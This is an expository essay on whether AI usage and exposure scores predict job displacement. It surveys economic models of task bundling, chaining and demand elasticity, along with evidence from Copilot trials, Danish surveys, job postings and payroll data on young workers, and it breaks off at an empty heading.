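Even if an employer's accurate and complete records show that AI now does two of the support clerk's five main tasks, the company won't necessarily need 40 percent fewer clerks. Forecasting a 40 percent cut assumes that automating some tasks leaves the others unchanged, and several economists have recently argued that it doesn't. Some of them still predict fewer jobs or lower pay, but for different reasons.

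### When one bad task spoils the rest

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) builds on a 1993 theory by the economist Michael Kremer, who named it after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. When every step of a job has to go right, one bad step can ruin the others, so the value of the whole is closer to the product of the steps' quality than to their sum. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, a worker divides a fixed number of hours among her tasks. When a machine takes over one task, she has more time for the others and does them better.

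Suppose the clerk works 40 hours a week and spends eight on each of five tasks: finding out what went wrong, checking the account, deciding on a refund, writing the reply and phoning customers who are still angry. Each task has a quality of 1, and the value of her week is the five qualities multiplied together, or 1. The company then buys software that checks accounts as well as she did. She now has ten hours for each of the other four tasks, their quality rises to 1.25, and the value of her week rises to 1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25 × 1, or about 2.44.

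| Tasks the software does | Clerk's hours on each remaining task | Quality of each remaining task | Value of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 1.25 | 2.44 |
| 2 | 13.3 | 1.67 | 4.63 |
| 3 | 20 | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| 4 | 40 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | None | None | 1 |

An exposure score would rise by 20 points with each row, but the clerk becomes more valuable as the software takes over the first three tasks. Giving it the fourth task makes the result worse, because by then she has 20 hours for that task and does it at a quality of 2.5, while the software's quality is 1. If the software takes all five, the value drops back to 1. The company might still choose that to save her wages, but it would lose most of what she and the software produced together.

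Handing the first task to the software raises the value of her week's work as long as the software does it more than 41 percent as well as she did. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores, which add up the risk to each task, will overstate displacement wherever tasks depend on one another like this.

The size of these gains depends on the assumption that quality rises in proportion to time, which is optimistic for a support desk. If a refund is correct after ten minutes, spending 20 minutes on it does not double its quality. If quality rose only with the square root of time, automating the first task would raise the value of the week by 56 percent instead of 144 percent. If extra time did not improve quality at all, the freed hours would have value only if there were more complaints to answer. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans uses examples that fit the model better, such as a manager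 who spends less time scheduling and more on a difficult negotiation.

The argument is also weak for jobs with few tasks. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Alex Imas and a co-author compare a management consultant, who has seven or eight tasks that depend on one another, with a long-haul truck driver, whose work is mostly driving. Consultants score high on exposure and drivers don't, yet reliable self-driving trucks could eliminate the driver's job at once. Usage logs wouldn't show this risk either, since drivers hardly appear in them.

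### Two jobs with the same average

AI often helps a little with many tasks, whereas the clerk's software took over whole tasks one at a time. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, model this more general case and find that two numbers describe the direct effect on an occupation within a company. These are the average exposure of its tasks and the concentration of that exposure, which measures how unevenly it is spread across the tasks and is calculated as the variance weighted by each task's importance.

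Suppose two jobs each have five equally important tasks. In the first, every task has an exposure of 0.4. In the second, two tasks have an exposure of 1 and three have 0. Both jobs average 0.4, so an occupation-level score would treat them as identical, but concentration is 0 in the first and 0.24 in the second. People in the second job can shift their time to the three unexposed tasks, while those in the first have no less exposed task to shift to. Hampole and colleagues contrast a customer service chatbot, which affects most of what a representative does, with a tool that files expense reports. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) give an older example of widespread exposure, the automatic telephone switches that displaced operators.

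Hampole and colleagues tested the model with résumés and job postings from 2010 to 2023. They identified the employees who built AI systems at each company and what those systems were for, then matched these uses to O*NET tasks with similar wording. Companies that adopt AI may have been growing anyway, so the researchers used the fact that each company tends to hire from the same universities, some of which began to produce many more AI graduates than others.

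An occupation with average exposure one standard deviation higher lost about 14.5 percent of its share of company employment over five years. A one-standard-deviation increase in how concentrated that exposure was in a few tasks raised the share by about 7.5 percent, offsetting roughly half of that loss. Average exposure and concentration usually rise together (their correlation is 0.67), so the most exposed jobs often have some of this protection. Companies that adopted AI also grew faster and hired more. As a result, compared with low-paid occupations, well-paid, highly exposed ones lost a little of their share of employment within their companies but slightly increased their share of all employment.

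These results come almost entirely from the AI of the 2010s, such as systems that detected fraud or forecast sales. A language model can help with most of an office worker's tasks, so it may raise the average without much concentration. The protection also eventually disappears as AI spreads through a job. If AI fully covers two of five equal tasks, concentration is 0.24. At four of five it is 0.16, and at five of five it is zero.

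Logs that sort use by task contain enough to estimate concentration as well as the average, but token totals don't.

### Simple tasks and expert tasks

*AI Exposure Scores* (2026) points out that standard scores can't separate how many tasks AI takes over from which tasks those are. Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that which tasks AI takes over matters a great deal, because removing a task changes who is able to do the rest of the job.

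Their main example concerns two kinds of clerk who did similar routine work about 40 years ago. Accounting software took over filing and basic arithmetic from accounting clerks and left them with reconciliation and problem-solving. Inventory systems and handheld scanners took the pricing and tracking calculations from inventory clerks, which had required training, and left them mostly counting and stocking shelves. According to *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), the essay in which Autor and Thompson describe these cases, the results were nearly opposite:

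| Occupation | What the software took over | Change in wages | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | The simpler tasks | +39% | −32% |
| Inventory clerks | The more expert tasks | −13% | +175% |

When a job loses its simple tasks, fewer people are qualified for what remains, and those who are can earn more. When it loses its expert tasks, many more people can do it, and the competition lowers the pay. To test this more widely, Autor and Thompson followed 303 occupations from 1980 to 2018 and measured the expertise in each task by how specialized the words in its description were. When an occupation's expertise requirement rose by one standard deviation, wages rose by 18 percent. Losing tasks of any kind separately reduced both pay and employment.

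In this account, using AI for chores leads to fewer jobs. The 32 percent fall in the number of accounting clerks would count as displacement, even though the clerks who remained were better paid. Heavy use on the hardest tasks could instead leave plenty of jobs at lower pay, a harm that a forecast of employment alone would miss.

This distinction is hard to identify from usage logs because the same task can be expert work in one job and simple in another. Proofreading, for example, is a chore for a professor but a skilled part of an editorial assistant's job. The inventory example may also be less clear-cut than it looks. Amazon pioneered these inventory systems while building an enormous warehouse workforce, so some of the job growth probably came from people buying more online and would have happened even if the job had become no easier to learn.

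### What sits next to the task

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) describes a job as a sequence of steps. A data scientist, for example, defines a question, finds the data, builds the analysis, drafts a report and presents it. If she has AI draft only the report, she has to check the report. If she has it find the data, run the analysis and draft the report, she may still check only the report. Each added step makes a failure more likely but doesn't add another check. The paper calls a run of steps handed over together a chain.

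Chains can lead a company to give AI work that it does badly. One of their examples has three steps in a row (the times could be in minutes):

| Step | Time by hand | Time to check one AI attempt | Chance that AI succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If the worker decides on each step separately, only the third is worth giving to AI, and the whole sequence takes 35.4 minutes. If she gives AI all three steps as a chain, they all succeed about a quarter of the time, so she needs about four attempts. She spends four minutes checking the end result of each attempt, for a total of 15.6 minutes. AI does the second step, even though it fails at that step 70 percent of the time, because the step is chained with the ones on either side.

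The same logic can keep AI out of a job that looks exposed. In another example, a workflow has two steps that suit AI fairly well and two that don't. If the two kinds alternate, the fastest arrangement uses no AI and takes 28 minutes. If the two suitable steps are adjacent, the company hands both to AI and the total falls to about 24 minutes, even though theoretical exposure is the same in both cases.

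All this depends on the worker being able to tell from the final result that something went wrong earlier. That may be a reasonable assumption for computer code that either runs or doesn't. But a report built on the wrong data can read perfectly well, and a worker who checks only the finished report will then miss the mistake.

Demirer and colleagues tested the theory on Handa and colleagues' Claude usage data, using a language model to estimate the order of each occupation's tasks. Tasks that people used Claude for tended to sit next to one another, in runs that averaged 1.45 tasks, longer than chance would produce. A task was 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to show AI use than similar tasks elsewhere if the task just before or after it did. That is a noticeable difference, since only 13 percent of tasks showed any use. AI use two places away made no clear difference.

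Scattered exposure went with less AI use in 525 business processes whose order practitioners had written down, but not detectably across O*NET occupations, where the order was a model's guess. The paper describes all of these results as associations. The Claude data pool many people's conversations, so two neighboring tasks can both show use even if no one ever handed them over together.

Chaining also makes the timing of automation hard to predict. In a two-step version of the model, a company uses no AI until the AI's quality reaches 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, then uses it for the easy step alone. At about 0.92, giving AI both steps becomes worthwhile. Between those two points, a log of the company's AI use would look much the same even as the AI improved.

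### How much more customers buy

Even if every clerk becomes more productive, the company has to decide whether to answer more complaints or employ fewer clerks. That depends largely on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. The effect on employment follows in four steps:

1. Employment equals output divided by output per worker, so L = Y / A.
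2. If wages stay the same and prices fall in line with costs, the price is proportional to 1 / A.
3. With an elasticity of ε, sales are proportional to the price raised to the power −ε, which makes them proportional to A^ε.
4. Dividing by A, employment is proportional to A^(ε − 1).

Suppose productivity rises by 25 percent. With an elasticity of 0.5, employment falls by about 11 percent (1.25^(−0.5) ≈ 0.89). With an elasticity of 2, employment rises by 25 percent, and with an elasticity of 1 it doesn't change.

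The more productive workers become, the more customers must buy to keep them all employed. In May 2026 Anthropic's Amodei suggested that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job" that remains, and does far more of it. If output per worker rose tenfold, customers would have to buy ten times as much to keep everyone employed. With a demand elasticity of 0.5, employment would instead fall by 68 percent. The same elasticity would mean 36 percent fewer clerks if the clerk whose week became 2.44 times as valuable produced 2.44 times the output.

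The formula gives an optimistic estimate of employment because it assumes that labor is the only cost and that customers get the whole saving. If prices fall by only half as much as costs, a 25 percent productivity gain with an elasticity of 2 slightly lowers employment instead of raising it by 25 percent.

For the support desk, the first assumption is the bigger problem, because customers buy the company's product, not its answers to complaints. If support wages are 5 percent of the company's costs, a 25 percent gain in the clerks' productivity lowers the product's price by only 1 percent. With an elasticity of 2, sales rise by 2 percent, and if complaints rise with sales, the company needs about 18 percent fewer clerks. An accounting firm is in a better position, since its clients pay for the accountants' work, and cheaper tax advice might attract people who used to go without.

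Demand can also be more elastic for one company than for a whole occupation. An accounting firm that cuts its prices may win clients from rivals and hire more accountants, while the total number of accountants falls. Growth at companies that use AI is therefore only weak evidence that an occupation is safe.

### Shrinking bottlenecks and split jobs

The clerk's last tasks protect her job only while software does them badly. In the five-task example, handing over the fourth task becomes worthwhile again once software can do each task 25 percent better than she originally did. Software would have to do the fifth task five times as well as she originally did to justify handing it over on quality alone, but the company would accept much less than that because it would also save her wage.

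Some bottlenecks will shrink sooner than others. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) ranks jobs by how easily AI companies could train a system on their tasks through reinforcement learning, in which the system practices and gets a reward for good results. AI can surpass the best human workers at tasks where a practice environment is cheap to build and results are easy to verify. Deciding whether a refund follows company policy is probably easier to practice this way than calming an angry customer.

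Imas and the co-author also argue that companies have the most reason to invest in automating a job's last remaining tasks. Spending $10 million to automate one task saves a company little if 19 others still need a person, but it saves the whole wage if that task is the only one left. A reader commenting under their essay concluded that workers in such jobs would become more and more valuable until the job suddenly vanished. If so, a good pay rise would be poor evidence that a job is secure.

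Many people can lose their jobs even if bottlenecks remain, because the company can split the work differently. Suppose it has 100 clerks and software takes over three of their five tasks. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, all 100 clerks spend two and a half times as long on each remaining task. But if customers are happy with the old quality, the company could have 40 clerks do only those two tasks and dismiss the other 60.

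Splitting a job takes extra time, because whoever takes over has to learn what has already happened. Demirer and colleagues give the example of a professor who wipes the board. A cleaner would cost less per minute, but fetching one in the middle of a lecture would waste more of the professor's time than it saved. AI can shorten these handovers by summarizing what has happened so far, which favors splitting jobs. It can also reduce the skill that a broad job requires, which favors keeping tasks together. Their model therefore doesn't predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower.

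Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds that automation splits a job when the machine has standardized interfaces that let others use its output without knowing the background. He also shows that tying tasks together can save the most senior job while the less expert role that used to do the automated task disappears. For example, the senior clerk who handles grievances might keep her job while the company stops hiring juniors.

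### Use that would point to displacement

Suppose the clerk's log starts with drafts of replies, which she edits. A few months later, she asks the AI to check the account, decide on the refund and write the reply in a single request, and she changes little. Then the help desk software starts sending the requests, and she reads one answer in ten. Her only remaining task is phoning angry customers, which a few clerks could do for the whole company. The AI is now used for most of her week's work, it handles consecutive tasks, and no person checks its work between them.

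The accountant might use just as many tokens, or more. She uses AI heavily to reconcile ledgers every month and sometimes to draft a memo, but she meets clients and decides disputed entries herself. She also checks each result before she acts on it, and she spends the hours she saves advising clients. Because her AI use is concentrated in a few tasks and broken up by her own work, these models give much less reason to expect the firm to do without her, though it might need fewer accountants if its clients don't want more advice.

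For the support desk, the manager would also have to compare growth in the total number of complaints answered with growth in the number answered per clerk. If the number per clerk grows faster, the company needs fewer clerks.

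## How workers' tasks changed after they took up AI tools

In Gans and Goldfarb's model, when software frees up some of a clerk's hours, she spends them on her remaining tasks. Several research groups have studied what people do with the time they save. Their findings matter for predicting automation because a worker's AI use can rise for different reasons.

Suppose the support clerk begins to draft refund letters with AI. Her workflow could change in any of these ways, and probably in several at once:

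- Her time moves to checking. She writes less and reads more drafts.
- She takes on new tasks. She looks after the team's prompts, or corrects replies that the help desk program got wrong.
- Her scope widens. She answers simple technical questions that she used to pass to another team.
- Her output grows. She closes more complaints in the same hours.
- She gives up a task. She no longer works on refund letters at all.

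Giving up a task comes closest to task automation, but all five changes could look alike in a log of her AI use.

### Less time on email, the same time in meetings

The best evidence of cause and effect comes from an experiment that Microsoft ran with 66 large companies between September 2023 and October 2024. Each company recruited staff and randomly chose some to receive Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant inside Outlook, Teams and Word, while the others kept their usual software for six months. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) analyzed activity records for the 7,137 workers. Because the choice was random, enthusiasm for AI can't explain the differences between the groups.

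Before the experiment, these workers spent an average of 11.7 hours a week on email. Receiving Copilot cut that by an average of 1.3 hours, counting people who barely used it. For workers who used it in at least half of the weeks because they had access, the estimated cut was 3.6 hours, or 31 percent. They also did their email in fewer blocks, which gave them about four more hours a week of extended focus time. They appear to have finished documents faster, but they didn't write significantly more of them.

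Workers used Copilot more in Teams, where it can summarize a video call, than in Outlook or Word, yet they spent as much time in meetings as before. Ranking tasks by Copilot use would therefore have wrongly predicted that meetings would shrink first. Dillon and colleagues distinguish habits that a worker can change alone, such as how to read email, from those that need coworkers to change too. The median worker in the experiment had only one close coworker with Copilot. But workers with more such coworkers behaved much the same, so Dillon and colleagues think that larger changes take time and effort from whole organizations.

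Microsoft sells Copilot, and its marketing team recruited the companies. The records contain no email or document text, so nobody can tell from them whether replies got worse. They also don't show what people did with the time outside Microsoft's programs. Workers in the comparison group could use ChatGPT, which may have made Copilot's effect look smaller than it was.

Copilot use varied widely between companies. The average worker with access used it in 75 percent of weeks at one company and 6 percent at another. Workers' employers explained 26 percent of the variation in use, while how much they had emailed, met and written beforehand explained only 12 percent. Use was therefore more closely related to the employer than to the kind of work.

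### More time on the work AI helped with

By contrast, software developers did more of the task that AI had made faster. GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where developers store and share code, sells an AI coding assistant called Copilot. It gave free access to people working on highly ranked open-source projects, whose code is public, but not to other developers. *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024) used this difference to study how access changes the way developers divide their work among tasks.

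Developers with free access to an AI tool shifted toward coding and away from project management. MIT Sloan reports that their project management activities fell by 24.9 percent, and gives the sample as 187,000 developers. They also worked more on their own and explored more new things, and less able developers changed the most. In GitHub's *Inside the research*, Hoffmann says the effects were strongest in the first year.

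AI tools probably affected email and coding in opposite ways because hardly anyone wants to send more email, while developers usually have more code they would like to write than time to write it. Handling email faster therefore saves time, but coding faster leads developers to write more code. A usage log would show AI use for both tasks, but it would show little of the project management that the developers dropped, because the tool mainly helped them with code.

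Open-source developers can largely choose their own tasks, while a company may insist that its engineers keep coordinating with each other. A drop in project management could also mean that projects suffered. Hoffmann and colleagues disclose that two of the paper's five authors work at Microsoft and GitHub. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (2025) predicts that other occupations will see the same effect, but Microsoft's own experiment gives this little support, because office workers in it did not write significantly more documents.

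### What Danish workers did with the time

Earlier experiments mostly covered a single task or occupation each. The best known is Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study of a call center, *Generative AI at Work*, in which AI helped the least experienced workers most. It remained unclear whether gains like these would change people's jobs or pay.

For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) worked with Denmark's national statistics office to survey people in 11 occupations that chatbots seemed likely to affect first, including customer support, accounting and software development. About 25,000 people answered in late 2024, and the researchers linked the answers to official monthly records of pay, hours and occupation. In an earlier version of the paper, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) put the average time saved by using chatbots at 3 percent, a little over an hour in a 40-hour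 week.

Of the Danish chatbot users surveyed, 85 percent said they moved saved time to other tasks, as Gans and Goldfarb's clerk does. The survey can't show whether they did those tasks any better as a result. About 30 percent spent more time on the same tasks that AI had sped up, and fewer than 10 percent took more breaks or leisure.

At workplaces that neither encouraged chatbots nor provided a company tool or training, 8 percent of chatbot users had entirely new tasks because of the technology. Where employers had taken such steps, about 17 percent did.

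About 42 percent of the new AI-related tasks involved producing content, 35 percent involved checking AI's output or its compliance with rules, and 26 percent involved fitting AI into the workplace, for example by writing a policy on its use. Some of the content tasks may not really be new. A marketing specialist who prompts AI for product descriptions that she used to write herself is arguably doing the same task in a different way. Checking and policy work more plausibly count as new tasks.

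Some of this work fell on people who don't use AI. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10 percent had extra work because of AI, mostly monitoring and responding to students' use of it. This work would not appear in logs of the teachers' own AI use.

The records also show that chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have changed occupation since ChatGPT's release, mostly into IT support and, to some extent, office work. The earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. This fits the call center result that people new to a job have the most to gain from AI. But Humlum and Vestergaard found no such pattern in customer support, perhaps because newcomers there must work within the company's established IT systems. They also can't be sure that chatbots helped people switch, because people who had just switched may have found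 chatbots more useful.

### How much of the change is selection

People who take up AI may differ from those who don't in ways unrelated to AI. The Danish users earned between 4 and 9 percent more than similar non-users, but the whole gap existed before ChatGPT. Humlum and Vestergaard found that pay and hours changed no differently for users than for non-users after ChatGPT's release, and they could rule out an average effect above 2 percent. They found no difference even for people who used chatbots daily or said they saved more than an hour a day. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots also did not change their headcount differently than other workplaces did.

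The survey covered only people who worked in one of the 11 occupations in mid-2024, so it missed those who had already left, although the workplace comparison includes them. The records end in December 2024, before AI agents were common. The method can't detect an effect that was the same for users and non-users, though Humlum and Vestergaard argue that any such effect must be small.

Henseke's European survey has a similar problem. Among people who use a computer at work, AI users were 12.9 percentage points more likely than comparable non-users to say that technology had removed some of their tasks, and 10.1 points more likely to say it had created new ones. The questions were about technology in general, so a clerk whose company had just replaced its accounting software could have said yes to both, and might have started using AI because the new software included it.

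To test whether using AI changes workers' tasks, Henseke sorted workers into 344 groups by country and broad occupation. He then used a shift-share design, predicting each group's AI use from how exposed the occupation is to AI and how common AI use is elsewhere in the country. If AI changes people's tasks, workers in exposed occupations in high-use countries should report more changes than their occupation or country alone would explain. He found no detectable effect, and concluded that much of the gap in task changes between users and non-users arises because people in changing jobs take up AI.

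His conclusion is much better supported for removed tasks than for new ones. For removed tasks, he estimates that a group in which everyone used AI would report 25 points fewer losses than one in which nobody did. The range of uncertainty barely reaches zero and excludes the original gap of 12.9 points. For new tasks, he estimates an increase of 10 points, almost exactly the original gap, but the true figure could plausibly lie between a fall of more than 20 points and a rise of more than 40. AI may well have created tasks for its European users without this test being able to detect it.

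### Work that nobody did before

Workers use AI for some tasks that nobody would otherwise have done. In Anthropic's August 2025 survey of its own staff, engineers and researchers estimated that 27 percent of their Claude-assisted work fell into this group, including documentation, nice-to-have dashboards, and experiments that would have cost too much to do by hand. They used Claude in 59 percent of their work, so roughly 16 percent of all their work would not have happened without it. An analyst reading the logs might count these tasks as automated, though nobody had been doing them before.

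Workers also took on a wider range of tasks. Back-end engineers built user interfaces, and researchers made their own data visualizations. Over six months, designing or planning code rose from 1 to 10 percent of Claude Code use, and building new features rose from 14 to 37 percent.

For most kinds of task, staff said they spent a little less time on average and produced considerably more. The company's records also show a rise in output, with each engineer completing 67 percent more code changes a day after it adopted Claude Code. But some people spent much more time on tasks they did with Claude, often because they had to clean up its code or work out what it had done.

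More than half of the workers said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20 percent of their work. They were among the heaviest users of AI, and they still checked most of its output.

Anthropic recruited the respondents through internal channels, and they judged their own productivity. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had found that experienced developers overestimate how much AI speeds them up when they work on code they know well. The models at the time were also much weaker than today's, and Anthropic's staff probably delegate more now that they run many agents at once.

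### What employers ask for in job postings

Workers can describe how their current jobs have changed, while job postings show what employers want from new hires. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, sampled 9.4 million of the more than 188 million American postings from January 2021 to June 2025. They had one language model list the tasks in each posting and another judge whether AI could halve the time each task takes. They used these judgments to give each posting an exposure score between 0 and 1. The average score peaked at 0.415 in early 2022, fell to 0.378 in 2023 and then partly recovered.

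Employers can lower the average score by hiring for different jobs or by asking for different tasks in the same job. Suppose half of all postings are for support clerks, with a score of 0.6, and half are for repair technicians, with a score of 0.2. The average is 0.4. Later, clerks make up only 40 percent of postings, and their score is 0.5 because employers now ask for more phone calls and less letter writing. The average falls by 0.08, to 0.32. The smaller share of clerk postings would have lowered it by 0.04 on its own, and the change in clerks' tasks by 0.05. The total fall is 0.01 less than the sum of the two because the change in tasks affects a smaller share of postings.

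Wang and colleagues made the same calculation for thousands of combinations of occupation, industry and seniority. These are the relative sizes of the three parts from the third quarter of 2023 onward, ignoring whether each raised or lowered the average:

| Postings | Hiring moved between jobs | Tasks changed within jobs | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52% | 39% | 9% |
| Junior | 60% | 18% | 22% |
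| Intermediate | 48% | 45% | 7% |
| Senior | 71% | 24% | 5% |

The second column is the closest evidence in this data that jobs changed without disappearing. Employers kept advertising the same kinds of job but asked for fewer of the tasks that AI can speed up. A score built on O*NET's task lists would not have shown this change, because O*NET updates each occupation's list only every few years.

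It is much less clear that AI was the cause. Wang and colleagues don't know which of these employers used AI. Senior hiring started to move away from exposed jobs in the second quarter of 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. Rising interest rates were also hurting finance and technology companies, which advertise many exposed jobs. When the researchers removed the effect of shifts between sectors, the hiring effect shrank but the changes within jobs stayed about the same size.

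The average score also fell only slightly, from 0.404 before ChatGPT to 0.389 after it. A job posting describes what an employer wants, which may not match what the new employee ends up doing. Some employers may also have begun to write their postings with AI, which could change the wording without changing the job.

### Whether workers gave up routine or skilled tasks

If Autor and Thompson are right that losing simple tasks raises pay and losing expert ones lowers it, the effect on pay depends on which tasks workers hand over to AI. The studies that recorded behavior mostly found that people cut back on chores. Office workers spent less time on email, and open-source developers did less project management. Anthropic's engineers gave Claude work that was easy to check, low-stakes or boring, and said they would not have enjoyed doing 44 percent of it themselves. They kept high-level design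 and decisions that depend on knowing the organization.

By contrast, Anthropic's January 2026 analysis of Claude usage found that if the tasks people brought to Claude were removed from every job, the remaining work would need less schooling overall. The researchers trained a model to estimate how many years of schooling each O*NET task requires, based on the schooling typical of occupations with similar tasks. The average task in the economy needed 13.2 years, and the average task people brought to Claude needed 14.4.

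The effect differed by job. Travel agents would no longer plan tour packages, which takes 13.5 years of schooling, but would still print tickets (12 years) and collect payments (11.5 years). Property managers would no longer do routine record-keeping but would still negotiate contracts and meet with boards. Under Autor and Thompson's theory, there would be more travel agents, at lower pay, and fewer property managers, at higher pay.

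But the calculation assumes that a task leaves the job once it appears in Claude's logs. Travel agents may still plan every trip, with Claude's help. Anthropic notes that when a conversation matches a teacher's task of lecturing, it is unclear whether the teacher lectures any less. The analysis projects what jobs would look like if people handed over everything they now use Claude for, and it contains no evidence that they have done so.

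Schooling is also a poor stand-in for expertise. By this measure, connecting wires to a circuit breaker is low-skill work, though most people couldn't do it safely. Expert work can also be tedious. Writing documentation for a complicated program bores many engineers, but few people outside the profession could do it. This may explain much of the conflict between the two kinds of evidence, because the engineers described what they found tedious, while Anthropic's model estimated who could do the task at all.

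So far, the direct evidence suggests that people have given up routine work, but it covers few occupations and mostly older tools. The rise in design and planning among the engineers' uses of Claude suggests that people may be starting to give up non-routine work too.

### Why people who delegate more are hopeful

In Anthropic's June 2026 survey of Claude users, 86 percent of respondents said AI had made them faster, 82 percent said it had widened the scope of what they could do, and 69 percent said it had improved quality. Fifty-seven percent felt that AI had made their skills more valuable. Respondents who delegated a larger share of their sessions were more likely to feel this, and they were also more hopeful about pay and job security.

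People who delegated more also thought that AI could already do more of their tasks. Anthropic suggests that they may have learned what AI can do by handing over whole tasks and seeing the results, or that they may have delegated because they already believed AI could do the work. Their delegation would be a useful sign of which tasks AI can take over only if they had learned from the results.

Anthropic tried to rule out enthusiasm as the reason for the optimism by controlling for how long each person had used Claude, and the results barely changed. This is a weak test, since new users can be very enthusiastic too. The sample also leans toward people with reasons to be hopeful. Managers made up 23 percent of respondents but hold 7 percent of American jobs, and a manager who delegates to AI may see it as extra staff. Anthropic left out anyone with fewer than five Claude sessions in the weeks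 it examined, so a clerk who lost her job to a help desk program would probably not be in the data.

Workers with at least 15 years of experience estimated that AI could do a smaller share of their tasks than workers in their first year did, by about 10 percentage points. They often said that AI lacks judgment and can't build trust or manage people. They may be right, or they may underestimate the tools because they know them less well than their own jobs.

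In Anthropic's December 2025 interviews with 81,000 Claude users, worry about displacement was greatest in the occupations where Claude does the most work and among people early in their careers. But individuals who delegate more to AI worry less. Both the workers in exposed occupations and the heavy delegators could be right, because a support desk that needs fewer clerks may keep those who are best at using AI.

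## Whether occupations with heavy AI use have lost jobs

If heavy AI use is an early sign of automation, employment should by now have weakened in the occupations where workers use AI most. Economists can check this against more than three years of payroll records, unemployment claims and household surveys since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The main studies have found no general loss of jobs there. Several have found that young people are having more trouble entering these occupations, but economists disagree about whether AI is the reason.

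### Young workers in the payroll records

The most detailed evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a paper that three Stanford economists released in August 2025 and revised a year later. It uses anonymized records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. The main sample has 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, at firms that appear in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026.

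They sorted occupations into fifths by theoretical exposure, using Eloundou and colleagues' ratings. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment grew by about 6 percent in the whole sample and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, it fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. If both groups of young workers had started with 100 people, the more exposed group would now have 89 and the other 110, so the more exposed group is 19 percent smaller than if it had kept pace. The same calculation with data up to July 2025 gave 15 percent.

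Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Among people aged 35 to 49, employment grew by about 10 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations, similar to the growth in less exposed ones.

The gap among young workers comes from reduced hiring in exposed occupations. Since 2022, the rate at which young people leave their employers has fallen at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed, so employers don't seem to be dismissing exposed young workers more often. Reduced hiring would still count as displacement if automation were the cause, but usage logs can't show it, because the people a company decides not to hire never appear in its logs.

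### Automated use and augmentative use

Measures of theoretical exposure to AI can't be used to test whether usage signals which jobs will be automated, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis with Anthropic's usage data. They scored each occupation by how much people use Claude for its tasks relative to the number of people in the job, and by the shares of that use that are automated and augmentative.

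Considered separately, heavy overall AI use and a high automated share of that use were associated with falling employment among workers aged 22 to 25. A high augmentative share was not associated with a decline, and the fifth of occupations with the highest augmentative share had some of the fastest employment growth.

The three scores overlap, since people in occupations with more Claude use also tend to delegate more. To separate them, the economists put all three into one regression, which estimates the link between employment and each score while holding the other two constant. These are the results with Anthropic's March 2025 data, as the difference in employment growth, in percentage points, for each standard deviation of the score:

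| Age | Automated share | Augmentative share | Overall use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8* | +1.6 | −2.9 |
| 26–30 | −3.6* | +1.0 | 0.0 |
| 31–34 | −1.7 | +1.4 | −1.7 |
| 35–40 | −1.4 | +0.4 | −2.3 |
| 41–49 | −0.8 | +2.4* | −2.0 |
| 50 and over | −0.6 | +1.5 | −3.7* |

An asterisk marks estimates that are distinguishable from zero at the 5 percent level. For the youngest workers, how much people use Claude has no clear link to employment once the regression accounts for how they use it. This result counts against predicting automation from token totals. It is more consistent with the idea behind Massenkoff and McCrory's observed exposure score, which gives automated use more weight than augmentative use.

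The link between automated use and lower employment also weakens steadily with workers' age, which is hard to explain by a change that affected whole occupations. If banks had simply needed fewer tellers, employment should have fallen among older tellers too.

The estimate for automated use holds up when the economists switch to Anthropic's later data, from September 2025 to April 2026, at −8.4 points for workers aged 22 to 25. The estimate for augmentative use is less stable. It stays positive for workers over 40, but for the youngest workers it changes from +1.6 to −1.0, and neither figure is distinguishable from zero. So there is decent evidence that young people's employment has fallen where people delegate to AI, but much weaker evidence that augmentative use helps them.

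The contrast may partly reflect which occupations fall in each group. In the March 2025 data, the occupations with the highest augmentative shares include registered nurses and general maintenance workers, whose employment probably has little to do with how people use Claude. Maintenance workers are also among those with the lowest automated shares. The comparison is therefore partly between office work and hospital or maintenance work. The economists got similar results after dropping occupations with little Claude use, which reduces this problem but perhaps doesn't eliminate it.

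Timing is a bigger limitation on using the result as a forecast. The usage data date from 2025 and 2026, but the employment change is measured from November 2022, and most of the gap between exposed and less exposed young workers had opened by July 2025. The regression shows that usage data can distinguish occupations where most of the decline in young workers had already happened from those without such a decline. A test of prediction would fix each occupation's score now and compare it with later employment. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* updates the payroll trends every month, so someone could run that test with little effort.

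An occupation's score is also weak evidence about one employer's staff. In the later data, customer service representatives and accountants are both among the occupations with the highest automated shares, so a warning based on this measure would be the same for a support clerk and an accountant.

The economists also compared states. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell furthest behind, by about 19 percent, in the states with the most Claude use relative to their workforce, and least in those with the least use. High-use states probably have more technology companies, so this comparison can't isolate AI's effect either.

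### Unemployment and new jobs

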